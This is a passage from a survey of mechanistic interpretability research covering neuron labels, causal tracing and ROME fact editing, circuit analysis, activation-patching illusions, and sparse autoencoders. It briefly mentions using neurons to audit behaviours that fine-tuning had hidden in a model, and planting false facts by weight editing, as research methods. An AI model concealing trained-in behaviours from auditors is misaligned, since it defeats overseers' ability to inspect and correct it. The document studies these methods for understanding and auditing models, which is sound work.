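The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted by a group under the name inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, counting how many neurons each model had to keep per token for the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In all four families of models that don't use a mixture of experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, for example from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3. But the number needed rose, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 to about 286,000 in the largest, because larger models have far more neurons. As models grow,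 labels for individual neurons may therefore get better while a full explanation of one prediction gets longer.

inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8 per cent leaves out an expert that Goodfire had left untouched, one that processes every token. Counting it, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12 per cent if the researcher ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The group had not yet checked this in Goodfire's model and saw reasons why it might not apply there. Despite its title, the post does not test the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

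### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Work on learned dictionaries, which were meant to replace neurons, gave neurons unexpected support. A transcoder, one kind of learned dictionary, is a second network that imitates one layer of a model using only a few active features at a time. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features were copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. These copies accounted for around half or more of all feature activations in the late layers, but there were few in early layers. They also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder, whereas the other features varied more from run to run.

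The same work shows where neuron labels fail. It used a language model to judge how well units could be told apart by the passages that activate them. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest passages, but clearly worse on passages from their whole range. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases, and found that a neuron can detect a phrase very well and still respond more strongly to something else. The chosen neurons separated texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.988. But the neuron's strongest example contained the phrase for almost none of the 1,500 phrases, compared with 75.6 per cent for the transcoder features.

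A neuron's label also depends on whether the researcher looks at what activates the neuron or at what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates on prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of its inputs does not mention the name. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this does not show that each neuron has only one meaning. They also found that making a model state a fact wrongly usually requires changing many neurons, most of them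 recognisably related to the fact, which fits the critique of knowledge neurons.

Goodfire has since moved from studying single neurons to studying groups. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together, and tested the groups on new prompts. Six neurons in six layers make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Deleting one has almost no effect, but deleting several changes the prediction. Redundancy like this would help explain why deleting the sentiment neuron made so little difference.

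The groups explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and the contributions of twelve or more of the model's 32 layers on 3.3 per cent. Shilov and colleagues say that the remaining prompts may reflect both the limits of their search and computations that no small group of neurons carries out. Even so, the figures show that people can be far from understanding a network whose neurons are readable.

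Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. When they used neurons to flag harmful text without training on labelled examples, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

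In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) also returns to Bolukbasi's question about datasets, asking which texts Goodfire's results rest on. The user proposes testing the descriptions on material unlike ordinary prose, such as nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also suggests a baseline, that an explanation of the model's behaviour should tell a researcher more than reading the prompt would. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90 per cent claim.

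## Whether an intervention shows what a component does

Probe scores and neuron labels are based on correlations with activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activation and record what the model then does. Amnesic probing had already used interventions to check probes, and many researchers expected them to solve the earlier problems. If overwriting one component and leaving everything else alone changes a model's answer, that component must be able to affect the answer, and a coincidence in the data can't explain the change. But the component may still play no part in how the model normally reaches that answer.

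### Removing an activation or replacing it

Most of this work uses transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors. Each token has a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while MLP layers, made of ordinary neurons, work on each token separately.

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model on a set of prompts, replaces the component's output with an uninformative value, lets the later layers compute as usual, and measures how much worse the model does. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated prompt.

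Activation patching replaces a component's activation with a meaningful value from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves one component's activation from that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems important for recalling where a landmark is.

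### Tracing a fact and then editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. They ran each prompt three times. In the clean run, the model read "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually lost the answer. In the last run they kept the noise but restored a single activation to its clean value. The effect of that activation is

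P(Seattle, noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle, noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP layers had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts when the model processes the subject's last token.

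They then tested the conclusion by editing. An MLP layer ends by multiplying its neurons' activations by a table of weights, W, which they treated as a memory of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of activations for a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream in response. To plant a false fact, they searched for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and changed the table to

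W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records how the layer's usual keys vary together, and its inverse keeps the change small for other subjects. This method is called ROME.

Meng and colleagues planted 7,500 false facts in a model, one at a time. The edited model preferred the false answer on 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it preferred the true answer 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, the location that tracing had identified. The team took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

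That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit. They compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, measured as the share of the possible rise in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved.

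ROME scored 99 per cent at its default layer and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at the default layer and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8 per cent.

When an edit succeeds almost everywhere, there is little variation for tracing to explain, so the 0.1 points are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. But a successful edit still cannot confirm that tracing found the right place if the edit also works where tracing found nothing. Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never added more than 3.2 points to the variation explained. It helped most on a task they had built to resemble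 tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

Hase and colleagues attribute this to information building up over many layers, so that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Nanda's example of the Eiffel Tower edit, which drowned out the old association without removing it, fits this explanation. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the original was stored. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, but conclude that it answers a different question, about where the model carries information as it reads a prompt. They tested only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights.

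### The circuit that picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attempted a more complete account, covering every step in one behaviour. They worked mainly at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification, which Gao later used for comparison. The model has to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right ending is "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

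The researchers worked backwards from the answer. For each head, they replaced its activation with one from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route from that head to the output. Three heads in the later layers mattered most, so they next looked for the heads that influenced those three, and continued towards the input. The main steps they found are:

- Duplicate-token heads notice that "John" has appeared before and record the position of the earlier "John".
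- S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads. Some of them make the right answer less likely, perhaps because this reduces the loss when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways. A faithful circuit does the task as well as the whole model when averages replace everything outside it, and theirs reached 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. In a minimal circuit every part matters, and each of their heads contributed at least 1 per cent of the logit difference. A complete circuit should perform about as well as the model when researchers remove the same heads from both. Their scores stayed close when the researchers removed heads at random or a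 class at a time, but a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference.

They reported that failure, along with another awkward result. A smaller circuit that left out several classes of head came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. The smaller circuit therefore scored better on faithfulness, even though they knew it was less complete.

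The team thought the model found the answer by spotting the repeated name, so they predicted that repeating the other name as well would confuse it. After an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The team conceded that somebody could have found such prompts without knowing about the circuit.

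### Components that compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that did not normally copy the name to the output had taken over. A researcher who relied on that ablation would have dismissed the heads that matter most. Suppose a head adds 3 units to the score of the right name, and a backup adds 2.8 when the head is gone. Ablating the head then lowers the score by only 0.2, which greatly understates what the head does when present.

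The team suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches units off at random and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer during the recall of a fact, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever token is leading. An ablation could therefore understate a component's effect, because removing a component that supports the leading token could also reduce this suppression.

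Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair is imperfect and varies considerably across prompts. One of the two mechanisms they describe arises because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before producing its scores. Removing a large contribution can make the stream smaller, and the division then magnifies whatever remains. Because the repair is uneven, researchers cannot correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every measured effect. A small effect can mean that a component contributes little or that the rest of the model has compensated for its removal.

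### How the test defines the task

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's output. Wang and colleagues found that replacing it with zeros gave noisy results, possibly because later layers rely on its usual value. They preferred averages, but every sentence in the task repeats a name, and an average over those sentences would still contain that clue. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, which removes the clue but keeps information about the grammar. Gao's stricter test averages over the whole training text, which removes the grammatical information too.

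Each of these choices changes the task the circuit must perform. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, surveyed the options and found that scores were highly sensitive to changes in method that look insignificant. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. A score of 87 per cent therefore applies to one way of removing everything outside the circuit, and a reader who does not know which way was used cannot compare it with another score.

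Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) similarly found that the measure of success and the way of corrupting the input can both change the result of patching. How well a model appears to perform a task also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other one 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the model's failures on the same task, puts its accuracy at about 80 per cent, though its prompts may also differ.

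### A direction that works but carries nothing

Patching a whole head or layer is imprecise if a feature occupies only one direction within it. Researchers therefore began to patch single directions, and to find them by optimisation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, looks for a direction that changes the output in the desired way when patched. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can find a direction that has this effect even though the model does not normally use it to produce the output.

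Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden layer is h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit passes the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but never affects the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, so the layer is (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with input 5, where the layer is (5, 0, 5). Along that direction, scaled to length 1, the two runs differ by 4/√2. Patching therefore adds (2, 2, 0) to the layer, which becomes (3, 2, 1), a value no input produces. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried the input. But patching either unit alone changes nothing, because the output ignores the first unit and the middle unit is zero in both runs. The combined direction differs between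 the runs only because of the first unit, and it affects the output only through the middle unit.

This could happen in the MLP layers of real models. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the direction that records which name comes first in the name-completion task. They searched in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and in the residual stream just after it. In both places they also patched the direction without its disconnected part, which later components do not read. For the residual stream, they approximated this as the part that the name-mover heads do not read.

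| What they patched | Fall in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer: direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP layer: same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP layer: all activations | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Residual stream: all activations | 123.6 | 54.8 |

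A fall above 100 per cent means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. In the residual stream, the direction works about as well without its disconnected part. In the MLP layer, the direction loses most of its effect without that part, and patching the entire layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In a control like the one for saliency maps, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones and still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect than the original.

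Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Directions in many layers could change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", but this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of each direction. They also showed that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. This may explain the result of Hase and colleagues, because an edit can work by opening a route the model does not normally use, whether or not the layer holds the fact. Makelov and colleagues advise searching for directions in the residual stream, which carries all information between layers, and checking them with further experiments on the components that write and read them.

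### The reply from the makers of the method

Several of the researchers who developed DAS rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that the patching results are therefore discoveries about the geometry of networks.

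They first tried to show that the test rejects a direction everybody accepts. In the toy network, the third unit clearly carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the same inputs of 1 and 5, patching along the remainder alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so under this test the third unit looks like an illusion too.

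This result depends on how the remainder is scaled. Makelov and colleagues define patching for a direction of length 1, and the remainder's length is about 0.45. If it is stretched to length 1, patching along it turns the layer into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov's code does this stretching and expect it to strengthen their case, but in this example it removes the discrepancy. With stretching, the test also fails to flag the illusory direction (1, 1, 0), because the toy's output depends on a single combination of hidden units, so the connected part of any direction is that same combination. The toy network therefore shows how the illusion arises but cannot validate the test for it, and that argument has to rest on the measurements on GPT-2.

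Wu and colleagues thought those measurements were weak. They considered a direction that flips 4.2 per cent of answers a failure to find anything, since DAS had reached about 85 per cent in their own work. They also distrusted the logit difference as a measure. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and patching lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with an effect of this size would together reverse the prediction. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because each direction there came from a single pair of facts, and a search trained on only one pair can learn to insert one answer without finding how the model represents locations.

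The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task, they too found the position signal in the residual stream, where their direction worked 70 per cent of the time, and hardly any of it in the MLP layer, where the figure was 4 per cent. The groups disagree about what should count as a part of the model. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of the toy model's hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role of the third unit, so neither description is better on algebraic grounds alone. But they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix MLP layers with other components, which appear to do different kinds of work.

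It is also unsettled what an intervention shows when it puts a model in a state that the model never otherwise enters. Wu and colleagues write that swapping activations between runs stays, by construction, within the range of activations that inputs can produce. This is true of swapping a whole layer but not of swapping one direction, as the layer (3, 2, 1) shows. Causal tracing has a similar weakness, because it feeds the model noisy vectors that no word has. The model's response to such a state is a fact about its weights, but it may not describe what the model does with ordinary text.

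### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 as a way to turn a claim about a circuit into something that can fail. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram that states which components matter and what property of the input each one carries. The diagram then implies that many swaps should make no difference. If a head carries only the position of the repeated name, its activation on a sentence about Mary and John should be interchangeable with its activation on a sentence about Anna and Tom, as long as the repeated name is in the same place. Any component that the diagram leaves out should be interchangeable with itself on any sentence at all. The procedure makes random swaps of every permitted kind throughout the network and computes

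share of performance kept = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

Here L is the loss, and L_random is the loss when researchers pair the model's outputs with the wrong inputs. A perfect explanation scores 1.

Wang and colleagues had run a simpler experiment with the same logic. They replaced the output of the duplicate-token heads and related heads with output from other sentences. When the repeated name was in a different position in those sentences, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the fall they got from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the name was different but the position was the same, the fall was under 8 per cent. This is good evidence that the heads pass on a position rather than a name, because the opposite result was quite possible.

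Causal scrubbing is a stricter test of an explanation than deleting everything outside a circuit, but researchers can still pass it easily. An explanation that treats every detail as relevant allows no activations to be swapped, so it scores 1 without explaining anything. The score is therefore meaningful only when considered with the explanation's size. Averaging over many sentences can also hide errors that cancel out.

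### Whether the circuit is the only one

A circuit can pass a test of faithfulness even if the model also uses another circuit for the same task. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one succeeds. Each circuit alone would pass the test. Wang and colleagues' own smaller circuit shows that this problem can also occur in real models. Wu and colleagues found another problem in one of the two layers that contain S-inhibition heads. The published circuit includes two heads in that layer, but patching a single direction in them worked less than 20 per cent of the time. Patching approached its full effect only when the direction drew on nearly all the heads in the layer.

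Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that when an ablation changes a model's behaviour, the result supports a claim only about that intervention on the prompts tested, and several explanations may fit it. Suppose an engineer finds that setting one layer's activations to a certain value makes a model refuse harmful requests. She has learned how to induce refusal under the conditions she tested, but not whether the layer is the model's refusal mechanism or whether the method will work on a new kind of jailbreak. To reduce the number of possible explanations, Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which quantity a study estimates, which interventions it allows, and which explanations its evidence cannot distinguish.

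Rival circuits are also a problem for benchmarks. Researchers have begun to automate the search for circuits, and an obvious way to score a search program is to check whether it recovers a published circuit. The indirect-object circuit is the natural choice, but it failed the hardest test its discoverers ran, so a program that found a more complete circuit could score lower than one that reproduced the published circuit.

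Language models used as interpretability researchers add another difficulty, because they may have already read the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 described the circuit in detail and listed its "canonical" heads from published work, which it wrongly credited to Anthropic. Scoring a model on whether it names those heads would reward memory as much as discovery. A network with hand-set weights avoids both problems, because its builder knows the circuit and can keep it unpublished, but a method that works on such a network may still fail on a trained one.

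## How much of a model a dictionary of features explains

Patching a whole layer is crude, and a search for a single direction can find one the model does not use. Researchers who build sparse autoencoders hoped to avoid both problems by learning all of a layer's features at once, before asking what any of them does. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the activation on each token is a sum of a few features from a very long list, and the task is to recover that list.

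### Building the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder reads an activation x and assigns a number to every entry in the dictionary, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds up the results. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used,

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

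x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and wᵢ is the set of weights that the encoder uses to detect it, while b and cᵢ are constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimise the average, over billions of activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its size. The directions have length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the numbers small and the directions long.

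Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three entries: (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for questions and (0.6, 0.8) for recipes. The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the French entry plus 4 times the question entry, and also 5 times the recipe entry. Both reconstructions are perfect, so without the penalty their losses would be equal. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so the loss is lower when only the recipe entry is active.

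The penalty also makes the numbers too low. If a feature's true strength is a, the value of f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2. Some later designs therefore limit the number of active entries directly. TopK, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers for each token.

The features in a dictionary come without labels, so researchers usually have a language model write and score the labels, as OpenAI did for neurons in 2023. As with neurons, a label that is too broad can still score well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every "stop" still scored highly on the 2023 test.

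### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken's team at Anthropic started with a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely. One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. Deleting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so studying neurons alone would not have revealed the feature.

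To test ordinary features, one member of the team scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, because the strongest examples alone can mislead. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In another test, Claude used the label for each feature or neuron to pick out the words it made more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50.

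Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The researchers trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in code, such as a misspelt variable name or a division by zero, but not to typos in English prose. Amplifying it made the model report an error in correct code, and suppressing it made the model predict what faulty code would have printed without the bug. These experiments are good evidence that some entries correspond to things the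 model uses.

In the same work, the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. About 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million. Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features for this model appears to include the dead ones. The remaining 12 million are just over 1 per cent of his guess of a billion concepts.

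Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Frequency explained much of the pattern. A concept was likely to have its own entry if it made up more than about one part in N of the training text, where N is the number of live entries. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live entries. Several features together can still represent a concept that has no entry. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would have taken much more compute than training the model.

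### Two measures of the dark matter

Researchers call the part of the activations that a dictionary leaves unexplained "dark matter". One measure of it is the share of variance unexplained, which is the reconstruction's average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation. Another is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

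A dictionary can leave little variance unexplained and still cause a large loss of performance. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 10 or −10 depending on the document's format, and later layers barely use it. The second is 1 if a sentence is negated and −1 if it is not, and the model's answer depends on it. If each value is equally likely, the variances are 100 and 1. A dictionary that reproduces the first number perfectly and always gives 0 for the second leaves 1/101 of the variance unexplained, or about 1 per cent. But replacing the layer's numbers with this reconstruction removes the information about negation that the model's answer depends on.

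The performance measure needs a scale, and the usual choice flatters the dictionary. Researchers often report

share of loss recovered = (L_zero − L_dictionary) / (L_zero − L_model)

where L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4, and by this measure it recovered 98.2 per cent. But setting the residual stream to zero destroys almost everything the model has computed up to that layer, so L_zero is enormous. If the loss were 2 for the intact model and 12 with zeros, for example, a loss of 2.18 with the dictionary would count as 98.2 per cent.

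Gao and colleagues therefore also asked how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss. With the dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This is the same result as the 98.2 per cent, on a scale that shows how much of the model's ability was lost.

For the one-layer model, a dictionary with 4,096 entries recovered 79 per cent of the loss, and one with 131,072 entries recovered 94.5 per cent. These scores can't be meaningfully compared with GPT-4's higher ones, because the baseline for the one-layer model removed only one MLP layer, while the baseline for GPT-4 removed the whole residual stream.

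A worse reconstruction of a layer's output can also preserve the model's predictions better. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in each layer, applied a learned linear correction, and compared the result with transcoders. The neurons reconstructed the layer's output considerably worse, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the originals. Some of the variance that transcoders capture therefore seems to matter little to the model's behaviour. However, they had trained the correction partly on the predictions themselves, which gave the neurons some advantage.

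### The error that remains as dictionaries grow

Whether the dark matter will disappear with scale is a central question for anyone who hopes for a complete explanation. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries. For 32 active features per token, it works out at roughly

unexplained share = 1.5 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where n is the number of entries. For 16 million entries, the first part is about 0.10, and the total is 0.30. A dictionary about 70 times as large would halve the first part and leave the 0.20 untouched. Allowing 128 active features per token lowers that floor only to about 0.18.

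The team had not expected a floor, and suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no short list of features can describe. The formula describes only the dictionary sizes they trained. They point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce any activation with a single entry, by having an entry for every point in the space. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, so getting below the floor by size alone might not be an achievement.

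Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested how well a linear function of x could predict each token's error vector, x − x̂. It predicted about half of the error, although the figure ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across dictionaries. The size of the error was even more predictable. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

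The predictable half of the error offers some hope because it shrank as dictionaries grew. If the dictionary has no entry for a feature, that feature's direction stays in the error, where a linear function of the activation can predict it. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size when the number of active features was fixed, and fell slightly in other layers.

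To test whether the two parts differ, the researchers trained a new sparse autoencoder on each. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the other part, and its features were about 5 points less interpretable. These differences are small, but each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error is not harmless noise. A more powerful procedure for choosing the active features lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but barely reduced the nonlinear part.

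Based on both studies, dictionaries of this kind will probably leave part of the model unexplained, however large they become. That supports Nanda's team and the critics against Amodei's hope of steady growth. A method that defines features differently might still find a short description of the unexplained part.

### Features that split, absorb others or fail to return

A larger dictionary adds missing features and also splits existing ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The loss doesn't show which of these, if any, matches the model's own concept.

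The sparsity penalty can also make a feature inactive on some of the inputs it appears to represent. If the earlier activation (3, 4) comes from a question in French, and such questions are common, the dictionary can represent it with the French and question entries, at a penalty of 7λ, or give French questions their own entry in the direction (0.6, 0.8), at a penalty of 5λ. The separate entry gives a lower loss, but it leaves the French entry inactive on French questions, even though that entry's strongest examples are all in French. Researchers call this problem feature absorption. David Chanin and colleagues, who named it in 2024, found features that seemed to mark a word's first letter but were inactive on some words that begin with it. Bricken and colleagues had already seen a similar gap in 2023. Their Arabic feature did not respond to the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic feature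 was active in exactly those places.

Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this overlap for transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3.

| Entries in dictionary | Entries with a close match in another run | Share of dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
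|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

Larger dictionaries from different runs overlapped less than smaller ones. If each run were finding a different part of the same very long true list, the overlap should have increased with size, so this result weakens the argument that entries without a match are not errors. In the smallest dictionary, 7,600 of the 9,800 stable entries were copies of single neurons.

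Bricken and colleagues found evidence in 2023 that features are stable across training runs. They trained a second transformer from a different random start and found counterparts to their Arabic, DNA, Hebrew and base64 features (base64 is a way of encoding data as text), with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. These results still hold, but the team had picked those four features because they were easy to analyse.

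### Random networks and random dictionaries

The randomisation test that some saliency maps failed in 2018 also applies to dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues ran a version of it before publishing. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, trained a dictionary on the shuffled model, and found mostly features for single tokens, along with others they could not interpret.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A language model labeled 100 features from each dictionary, then used each label to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in a passage. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks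 overlapped. The gap was wider in the smaller models, which fits the 2023 result. Scores were near chance in a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

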